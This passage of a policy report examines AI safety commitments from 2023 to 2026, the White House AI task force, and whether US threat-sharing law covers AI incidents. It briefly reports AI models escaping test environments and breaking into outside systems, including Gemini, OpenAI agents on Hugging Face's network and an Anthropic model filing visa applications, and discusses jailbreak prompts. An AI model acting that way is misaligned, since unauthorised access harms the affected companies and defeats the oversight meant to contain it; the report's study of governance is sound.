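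The companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, but the commitments set no deadline and gave nobody the job of checking. In an NPR report, *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (Michigan Public, 2023), White House chief of staff Jeff Zients said the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments. He added that it also needed legislation, which implied that its existing powers were weak.

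Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI followed up by launching the Frontier Model Forum, as Ee and O'Brien noted. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among its founders.

The list of signers also grew. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined in September 2023 (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for that second round, has the same provision on model weights as the first. Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). That brought the total to 16 companies, which did not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

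### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and the original list of 16 signers. The list was much more international than the American one, with Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. xAI also signed this time. Apple and Nvidia were not on the original list. Neither were Alibaba and DeepSeek, so China had little representation.

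The signers first reaffirmed a list of current best practices that closely follows the eight American promises, including the one about model weights. Each company then went beyond what the White House had asked for by agreeing to publish, before the next summit in France, a safety framework that sets out how it handles severe risks.

In outline, the framework required a company to assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, during training. The company also had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it would keep risks below them, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". If it couldn't keep risks below the thresholds, it was not to develop or deploy the model.

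As written, that last promise is far stronger than anything in the 2023 text. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds. Signers agreed that trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", should have input on these thresholds, and that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed one. But a company that dislikes a limit can choose a looser one, and it can revise its approach later as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

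The Seoul text was easier to check than its predecessor in one way, because it set a deadline. By the time of the French summit, anyone could look online to see whether a company had published a framework, though it is harder to tell whether companies then followed their frameworks. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They would share more detail privately with trusted parties such as their home governments. They only had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing them, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders were involved.

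The approaching deadline may have prompted more companies to sign. The UK government added signers to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Seoul summit was the second in an international series. At the first, the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the participating countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the event, a method that the Seoul summit later made more formal.

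Governments as well as companies made commitments in Seoul. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, which built on the work at Bletchley, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* explains that the signatories of the ministerial statement agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that China did not sign this statement and that the signatories aimed to have proposals ready for the French summit. If they had done so, companies would have had an outside standard to compare their own thresholds with.

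Governments did not manage to agree on shared thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the final statement contained none. France, the host, devoted much of the programme to investment, jobs and public benefits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement, and the British government complained, among other things, that it didn't deal adequately with national security. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

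India named the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. AI companies' new promises there were about sharing aggregate data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Both may be useful, but neither helps prevent model theft or contain agents.

Governments' work on AI security had moved to smaller groups and national bodies. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, energy systems and networks that AI supply chains depend on, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Britain, South Korea and India signed, so France was the only former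 summit host missing. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings.

A summit that admits nearly everyone can produce a norm with wide support, but countries that suspect each other of stealing models won't agree on much about preventing theft. A group of allies can agree on more, but it leaves out the country that American officials worry about most. The San Francisco Declaration also doesn't bind any companies, since only governments signed it.

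### The White House Accord of September 2026

The accord came together during a difficult month for AI developers. On 23 September, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) wrote in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* that Google had disclosed the previous week that its Gemini model got into three real companies without authorisation during testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had made similar disclosures.

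Six days later, technology executives came to the White House for lunch and signed the accord at the end of the meeting, according to El Cronista. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. President Trump also signed, which Biden had not done in 2023, and posted the page on Truth Social, his social network.

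Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Both had signed in 2023 and in Seoul, both develop their own models, and both rent computing power to other developers, so their absence is notable. All six signers are American.

The core of the accord is "four layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the wording. The original accord was a set of principles. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes the later meeting, on 3 December, that added the dates.

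| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; make sure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
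| Internal team | Give a team the power to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether those same controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Appoint an independent committee of directors to oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed | Aim for the committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and review compliance |

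The layers are meant to catch one another's failures. Suppose an engineer sets up a test environment to keep a hacking model off the internet, but the environment has a hole. The internal team should find the hole when it checks the controls. If the team misses it, or a manager overrules the team, the auditor has another chance to catch it. The auditor's report then goes to directors who don't run the project and can ask why nobody fixed the hole.

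The accord's design closely resembles how large listed companies oversee their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a committee of independent directors. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress also created a board to inspect the auditors, but the accord has no equivalent. Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Audits could therefore range from spending months inside a company's systems to reading a few documents.

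The accord therefore specifies who must be in place but is vague about what they must achieve. By January outsiders should be able to find out whether Meta has hired an auditor, but they may not know whether the audit was any good. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the findings or sets a level of risk at which it must stop, though the Seoul text did set such a level, at least in principle.

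The main security worry had also changed. In 2023 and in Seoul, companies promised to protect model weights from thieves and insiders. The four layers don't mention weights. Their most specific security clause is about a company's own models breaking into other people's systems, probably because of what the signers had experienced that summer and autumn. Theft was still a problem, but all the signers had made the older promise in both earlier texts except Nvidia and xAI, which had each made it in one.

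### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the signing. He had already floated the idea in September. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names its four leaders, who report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), chairs the task force.
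- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering.
- Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

Trump's AI task force also includes the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

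The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day countdown. The deadline is therefore about 12 February 2027. Members also agreed at the meeting to commission a study from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

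Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run the working group on the accord, while Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government of incidents. The task force's first case was a test model from Anthropic that had submitted visa applications.

When Trump announced the task force, it had no role in enforcing the accord, as El Cronista observed. The working group has since given it a nearly supervisory role, but it still has no legal power to punish a company that misses a deadline.

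By 5 December the task force had produced a charter, a commissioned study, a public warning to developers, advice to agencies on limiting liability, and the timetable for the accord. The timetable is probably the most useful, because it gave open-ended promises deadlines that a company can visibly miss. It took nine weeks to arrive, and the first deadline was still almost four weeks away. The task force had not published its main report. According to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg, its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

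### Promises or laws

Supporters of voluntary commitments like their speed. The Biden administration went from its first meeting with chief executives to a finished text in about two months, while Congress had passed nothing comparable. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president, at the launch of the accord, praised the White House's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

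Nobody yet knows the best way to test whether an AI agent will stay inside its limits, and a law that required one method in 2024 might have forced companies to run an outdated test in 2026. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments kept the right to change their approach partly for this reason. But a company can use the same freedom to drop a promise that has become expensive to keep.

Peer pressure is another attraction. In 2023 a White House official told reporters that other companies would see that they too had an obligation to meet the standards, and nine more signed over the following year. This is some evidence that a public list draws in other companies. It is weaker evidence that peer pressure leads companies to make sacrifices, because a company such as Adobe or Salesforce gave up little by promising to guard models more powerful than GPT-4. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon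 in 2026 suggests that large companies can resist the pressure when they want to.

Critics object first to who takes part. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR in 2023 that companies should join the conversation but shouldn't lead it, and that people without a profit motive needed a voice. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, said established companies can shape such rules to suit themselves while newcomers have no say, Michigan Public reported.

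Biden's White House held listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights groups the same month as the signing. Trump assigned his task force to deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. But being consulted is different from helping to draft the commitments, and no consumer group or union signed any of the three texts. Menaldo's newcomers are welcome to join, but that doesn't help them much, since they can only sign what the bigger companies have already agreed.

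The more serious complaint is that pledges may replace laws. Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers of Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which studies threats to critical infrastructure, credited developers for transparency and for some pauses, but argued that the country can't rely on voluntary restraint alone. They want independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, with access comparable to an employee's and the freedom to publish safety findings. They also want officials to be able to order limits or a temporary halt when a model's abilities exceed its safeguards.

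The accord and the proposal from Cilluffo and Sellers differ in what happens when an auditor finds that a model keeps escaping from its test environment. Under the accord, the auditor tells the board committee, which should make sure the problem gets fixed. If the directors continue anyway because a rival is about to release something better, the accord gives nobody outside the company a way to stop them. Under the proposal, the evaluator could publish the finding and an official could suspend the work.

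Kupor said in October that the government wasn't "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action, and he pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Ferguson's FTC can also pursue companies that deceive consumers, so a signer that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor would be taking a legal risk.

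These are reasonable points, but they mostly concern what happens after somebody has suffered harm or told a lie. A product liability case can take years and does little for a hospital while an AI agent is breaking into its systems.

Supporters have a better reply based on the politics of 2026. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, even though some industry leaders asked for it in the weeks before the accord, as El Cronista reported. The realistic alternative to a one-page pledge in September 2026 was therefore probably no federal text at all, and an auditor without legal backing is better than no auditor. But those leaders' requests for regulation also undermine the argument that industry must be free to police itself.

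### How a promise becomes a law

All three texts left room for binding rules later. The companies intended their 2023 promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described them as only a first step towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the step valuable but said it had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Even the 2026 signers accepted that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted by The Western Journal.

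One route to commitments is an industry standard. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the regular meetings promised in the accord could produce one, and Clayton may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation to do so. Clayton has compared the task with finance, where regulators and the industry developed risk models together. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because American stockbrokers must belong to their self-regulatory body, which can fine them and which the SEC supervises. An AI body that companies could leave at will would be much weaker.

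Voluntary commitments can also be written into statute, as has happened with the promise to protect model weights. Seven companies made that promise at the White House in July 2023. Sixteen made it in Seoul in May 2024, in almost identical words, and also promised to publish a safety framework. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and secure unreleased model weights. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

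The California law had origins other than Seoul, including an earlier, stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, so Seoul can't be said to have caused it. But the legislators did build on companies' voluntary practice, noting in the act that major developers already published frameworks and that not all of them did this well enough to protect the public. These working examples also made it harder for companies to dismiss the requirement as impractical.

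The law covers any developer that meets its size thresholds, whether or not the company signed a pledge, and a company that breaks its published framework now risks a fine as well as embarrassment. However, companies still write their own frameworks and choose their own risk thresholds, so the law has the same weakness as the Seoul text.

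## What does the law protect when a firm shares threat information?

When a company promises to share threat information, its lawyers still have to approve each disclosure. They will want to know whether a customer could sue over the shared data, and whether exchanging information with a rival could look like collusion. In the United States, the main law addressing these concerns is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lawyers often call "CISA 2015" to distinguish it from the agency CISA. The act clearly covers ordinary threat data, but how far it covers information about AI models is uncertain. As of 5 December 2026, it was due to expire in six days.

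### What counts as threat information

The act protects the sharing of two things: cyber threat indicators and defensive measures.

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), an indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" such things as hostile scanning of a network, a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, the remote control of a hacked machine, or the harm an incident caused. The definition also covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, provided that no other law forbids disclosing it.

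The law's protection therefore depends largely on what counts as a "cybersecurity threat". The act defines it as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the data on it. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects. It also excludes actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service, which matters a good deal for AI.

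A defensive measure is a technique or tool that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a rule that searches for "artex" in file names. The definition excludes anything that damages or breaks into another organisation's system without its consent, so a company gets no protection for hacking back.

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets almost anyone, including a company, a charity or a city-run water utility, share threat information with any other non-federal body or with the federal government. Sharing is voluntary, and the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* bars officials from using the act to demand information or to make a federal contract depend on sharing. The Super Intelligence Force would therefore have needed another legal basis when it told developers to report incidents or face consequences.

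Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, or run software that does so. The duty covers only information the company knows is personal when it shares the indicator. A hospital that receives a phishing email can share the sender's address and the malicious link, but should take out the name of any patient in the text. An AI developer's chat logs are harder to clean, because users mention their employers and illnesses in the middle of long conversations.

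### What a company gets in return

The protections come mostly from the U.S. Code's sections on sharing with the government and on liability.

| Protection | What the company gets | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit over the sharing or receipt of an indicator | Electronic sharing with the federal government must normally go through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) |
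| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange threat information and help each other deal with a threat | No cover for price-fixing, customer lists or plans for future competition |
| Public records | Agencies must withhold the information from people who request it | A court may still require disclosure in a criminal case |
| Privilege | Giving information to the federal government doesn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection | The clause doesn't mention sharing between companies |
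| Regulatory use | No government may use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement | It may inform cybersecurity rules for information systems |

A company that emails an indicator straight to an FBI agent may not be shielded from lawsuits, though it keeps the protections on public records, privilege and regulatory use. The liability shield does cover follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has already shared, and it covers a regulated company that tells its own federal regulator about a threat. The president can also designate another agency to receive indicators, though not the Pentagon or the NSA. Wiley's *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* lists direct sharing with agencies other than DHS among the questions for Congress.

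The protection from lawsuits also covers only the sharing. If a company stored passwords carelessly and lost them, its customers can still sue over that carelessness, even if the company promptly warned others. The act overrides other laws that restrict sharing, including state laws, but it doesn't override contracts, so a developer that has promised a business customer confidentiality still has to keep that promise.

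The ban on regulatory use is also limited. It protects only "lawful" activities, and it covers only the information the government received under the act, so a regulator can still request the underlying facts. Prosecutors are less restricted, because the government may use shared indicators to pursue identity theft, espionage, trade secret theft and computer hacking. The act therefore doesn't remove the legal risk to a developer that reports its own agent's break-in to the FBI.

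### Does the act cover AI threats?

Nobody has settled which AI problems the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) points out that DHS updated its guidance on the act in November 2025 without mentioning AI. It argues that companies can't tell what is covered, and that this doubt discourages them from sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) also notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI. Except in the simplest cases, any answer depends on interpreting language written for older threats, and a court could disagree with that interpretation.

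The act clearly covers the simplest case, a malicious network address, such as any of the 102 in the FBI's December warning. Whether a person or an AI tool was using the address doesn't matter, because the definition concerns what happened to the network.

Whether the act covers jailbreak prompts is debatable. A jailbreak prompt defeats a control, but the act defines a security control as one that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A prompt that makes a bank's AI assistant reveal customers' records defeats such a control. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't take anything from the chatbot's system or damage anything on it, so the refusal it got around may not be a security control in the legal sense. The user may only have broken the terms of service, which the act excludes.

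Many of the prompts that developers would most like to share fall between these two. Suppose a hacker tricks a model into writing attack code. If the hacker then uses it against a hospital, the developer seems to have a good argument that the prompt is an attribute of a threat to the hospital. The argument seems weaker if the developer blocked the account before the hacker had chosen a target.

The act mostly doesn't cover evaluations that show a model has a dangerous skill. A report that a model completed most of a set of hacking exercises describes what somebody could do with the model, not an action against a real system, so on a plain reading it describes no cybersecurity threat. A result about biological weapons is even further outside the act. But if the model found a real flaw in widely used software during the test, the description of that flaw is an indicator, even though the model's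 score isn't. A careful company would put the flaw and the score in separate documents.

An evaluation that doesn't count as an indicator gets none of the protections in the table, so CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with developers matter more here than the act does.

The law partly covers information about an AI agent that leaves its test environment. The definition of a threat doesn't require a human attacker or bad intentions, so the traces that OpenAI's models left on Hugging Face's network almost certainly qualify, as do the flaws they used and the account of what they took. Since both companies are private, OpenAI could have shared details of this kind directly with Hugging Face when it contacted the company on 20 July, and the law would have protected it without DHS being involved.

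It is less clear whether the act covers an explanation of why the agent did it. Other developers would want to know how OpenAI had trained the models, what task it had set them and whether earlier tests had given any warning. Some of this might count as describing a method of defeating a control, but much of it is ordinary research information, and some is commercially valuable. If the agent had escaped its test environment but never left the developer's own network, the hole in the environment would probably count as a vulnerability, but it is doubtful that the act would cover the rest of the explanation. The act does not protect the developer from a lawsuit over the break-in itself.

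Distillation has a similar problem. The copier gets the model's answers through an ordinary account, often by breaking the terms of service on a large scale. CNAS wants Congress to state explicitly that companies may share signs of distillation, such as unusual query patterns and coordinated extraction. Developers may be able to argue that such sharing is already lawful where the copier used fake accounts or stolen credentials. They shouldn't have to rely on that argument, since the accounts often look harmless until several developers compare them.

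### Talking to competitors

Antitrust law matters more to AI developers than to most companies because a few fierce rivals hold most of the useful information. The act lets them exchange indicators and help each other investigate a threat. It doesn't let them discuss prices, customer lists or "future competitive planning", and some safety information is hard to separate from such plans. For example, a developer that warns its rivals about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model also reveals what it is about to sell.

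Agreeing to act together on a warning is riskier than sharing it. If three developers exchanged details of a jailbreak and each fixed its own model, they would have a strong case for the antitrust exemption, provided the jailbreak counted as an indicator. If they agreed that none would release a new model until all had fixed the problem, they would be coordinating when products reach the market. The exemption covers "assistance" in reducing a threat, but relying on it for a joint delay would be risky without first asking the antitrust authorities.

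Some protection predates the act. In their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014), the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They had in mind technical data, such as malware signatures, which they distinguished from prices and business plans. The statement would still be useful if the act expired, but it reflects only the views of two federal agencies, and a state or a private competitor could still sue. In December 2024 the same agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left developers with less guidance on cooperation that goes beyond technical data.

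A group of firms that gives a federal agency collective advice usually has to meet in public and open its records under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS set up in 2006, was exempt, so power companies, banks and others could use it to discuss weaknesses with officials in private.

DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025. Companies could still exchange indicators, and each could still talk to an agency alone, but they lost a safe way to meet and advise the government as a group, which is roughly what a forum on AI security would be for. By early 2026 DHS was working on a successor called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience, or ANCHOR. Companies will care most about whether any successor has CIPAC's exemption from open-meeting rules, because few of them will describe an unfixed flaw in a meeting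 that a journalist can attend.

### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress set the act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. It has since lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

Congress ended the first lapse in CISA 2015 with the bill that reopened the government after a shutdown, and set a new expiry date of 30 January (Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025)). The February renewal ran to 30 September 2026 and changed only the expiry date (Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*). A stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September then moved the deadline to 11 December.

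The act was therefore in force on 5 December 2026. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify* reported that negotiators were working on another stopgap that would last into late March. Representative Joe Courtney said on 5 December that he expected one, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*. The last stopgap extended the act, so a new one probably would too, but Congress hadn't passed one yet.

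If the act lapses again, information that a company shared beforehand stays protected, but information it shares during the gap may not be. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date, which would help a company that shared in October 2025, though the company couldn't have known that at the time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that repeated short renewals made it hard for companies to know whether they could rely on the act in long-term plans.

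The House has passed a defence bill whose Section 1706 would extend the act through 2035, add a definition of AI and update the government's sharing procedures, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate's own defence bill failed a procedural vote in July by 50 to 46. A definition of AI would be welcome, but it wouldn't by itself decide whether a jailbreak prompt is an indicator. Congress would have to change the definition of a threat or a security control to do that.

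The main opponent of a long renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants the renewal to ban federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have a 56 to 44 Senate majority. Paul will lose the chair when they take over in January, which should improve the chances of a long extension, though he could still slow one down.

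### Is the act worth keeping?

Industry groups say that companies would share much less without the act. Thirty-five business associations wrote to Congress on 1 November that defenders' speed depends on the legal certainty it provides. Other associations had warned in July that a lapse would put Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, "fundamentally at risk" (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026)).

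CNAS illustrates the problem with the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000. A financial industry body knew about the virus hours before the government did but didn't directly alert the relevant agencies, and the virus later infected an estimated 10 percent of the world's internet-connected devices. A warning could have been valuable, but fear of lawsuits may not have been the reason there wasn't one, since the body may not have had anyone to call.

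There is better evidence that the act helped. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Cybersecurity* (2025) found that policies adopted under the act had helped federal and non-federal bodies share information. But Congress can't tell from that finding how much sharing would stop without the act.

The two lapses are a rough test of the more dramatic predictions, and they don't support them. One congressional staffer had estimated that an expiry would cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent. A March 2026 CNAS article co-written by Michael Daniel, the head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, quoted this figure and itself predicted a sharp decline in sharing without the act. By October, Daniel had told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension, according to Bureaucracy Times. Computer Weekly's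 *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* also judged that the first lapse had little practical effect.

However, a six-week lapse is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a permanent one. Companies had good reason to expect a renewal, and many share through membership contracts that stayed in force. Lawyers might well give different advice if Congress let the act expire permanently. The 80 to 90 percent estimate still looks far too high for a short lapse, but nobody has published the before-and-after count needed for a better one.

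Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the bill in 2015, mainly because of what its terms might mean for personal data. The act requires DHS to pass indicators automatically to several other departments, including the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The government can use them for some purposes that have little to do with computer security, such as responding to a specific threat of serious economic harm. A person whose data was wrongly shared may be unable to sue the company that shared it if the company followed the act's procedures.

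Supporters reply that the feared abuses haven't appeared. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the act. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company breaks the rule only if it fails to remove information it knows to be personal, and the government's automated exchange mostly carries indicators from agencies rather than companies.

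AI makes the privacy objection stronger, because a conversation with a chatbot can reveal far more about a person than a network address does. If Congress extends the act to jailbreaks and misuse of models, it should probably also tighten the duty to remove personal data, for example by requiring companies to share only the prompt, without the surrounding conversation, when that is enough. Industry would lose little, because defenders rarely need to know who typed the prompt.

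### What companies still fear

The act can't ease a company's worries about the government itself. In November 2026 GAO said experts were concerned that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, Bureaucracy Times reported. Two disputes that year gave AI developers more specific reasons to be careful.

In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety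 probe*, 2026).

The 2015 Sharing Act offers little protection here. If a developer reported an incident through DHS, the FTC might be unable to use that report in an enforcement action, but it could still subpoena the developer's own records of the incident. A developer's lawyer would also notice that Andrew Ferguson is demanding documents as FTC chairman while asking for candour as a leader of the Super Intelligence Force. But a company shouldn't be able to escape a consumer protection investigation by first sharing a few threat indicators.

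The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about military use of the company's Claude models, not about sharing threat information. Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use the models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

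The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood as of mid-November.

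Neither ruling was about sharing threat information, but the appeals court treated a developer's ability to change or restrict a deployed model as a risk. A cautious company might therefore tell the government less about that ability. Or it might decide that it now needs good relations with agencies even more, and share more with them.

There is no public evidence that the subpoenas or the designation reduced sharing. When Brett Leatherman complained in September that companies were growing more reluctant to share, he was describing a trend over several years, and the FTC had not yet confirmed its subpoenas. The Super Intelligence Force itself advised agencies to limit developers' liability for incidents, which is the best sign that the worry is reasonable, but a company can't use that advice to get a lawsuit dismissed.

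## How do firms and agencies exchange threat information day to day?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that report threats. In the United States, most reports go through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which companies run for their own sectors, and two services run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These channels receive the reports, check them and pass them on. Of the two CISA services, Automated Indicator Sharing moves data between computers, while the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) puts CISA's staff in direct contact with companies. The channels were built to share malicious files and network addresses, and are less suited to attacks on AI models.

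### What an ISAC does

Members of an ISAC report what they have seen on their networks. The centre's analysts compare the reports, ask questions and send alerts to the other members. Their main advantage is knowing the sector. A water utility, for example, needs to hear about the controllers that run its pumps but has no use for most software warnings. ISACs also relay government news. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) summarised the news for water utilities two days after the launch.

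Companies still think the ISAC model is worth paying for. In 2026 AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and five other communications companies founded a nonprofit centre, the C2 ISAC, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026). The sector already had an ISAC coordinated through CISA. The founders' security chiefs make up the new centre's first board, and its executive director used to work at CISA and the FBI.

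Poorer organisations have lost federal support for cybersecurity. The Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments, and according to a letter from Senate Democrats, DHS made it their primary source of round-the-clock monitoring in 2010. The Trump administration has since ended its federal funding. Congress also failed to renew a cybersecurity grant programme for states and towns. In Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026), Mark Montgomery, a former naval officer who studies infrastructure security, said that small public utilities "don't have two wood nickels to rub together" for cybersecurity. He thought they now had no way to pay for proper defences against ransomware or foreign governments.

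### Automated Indicator Sharing

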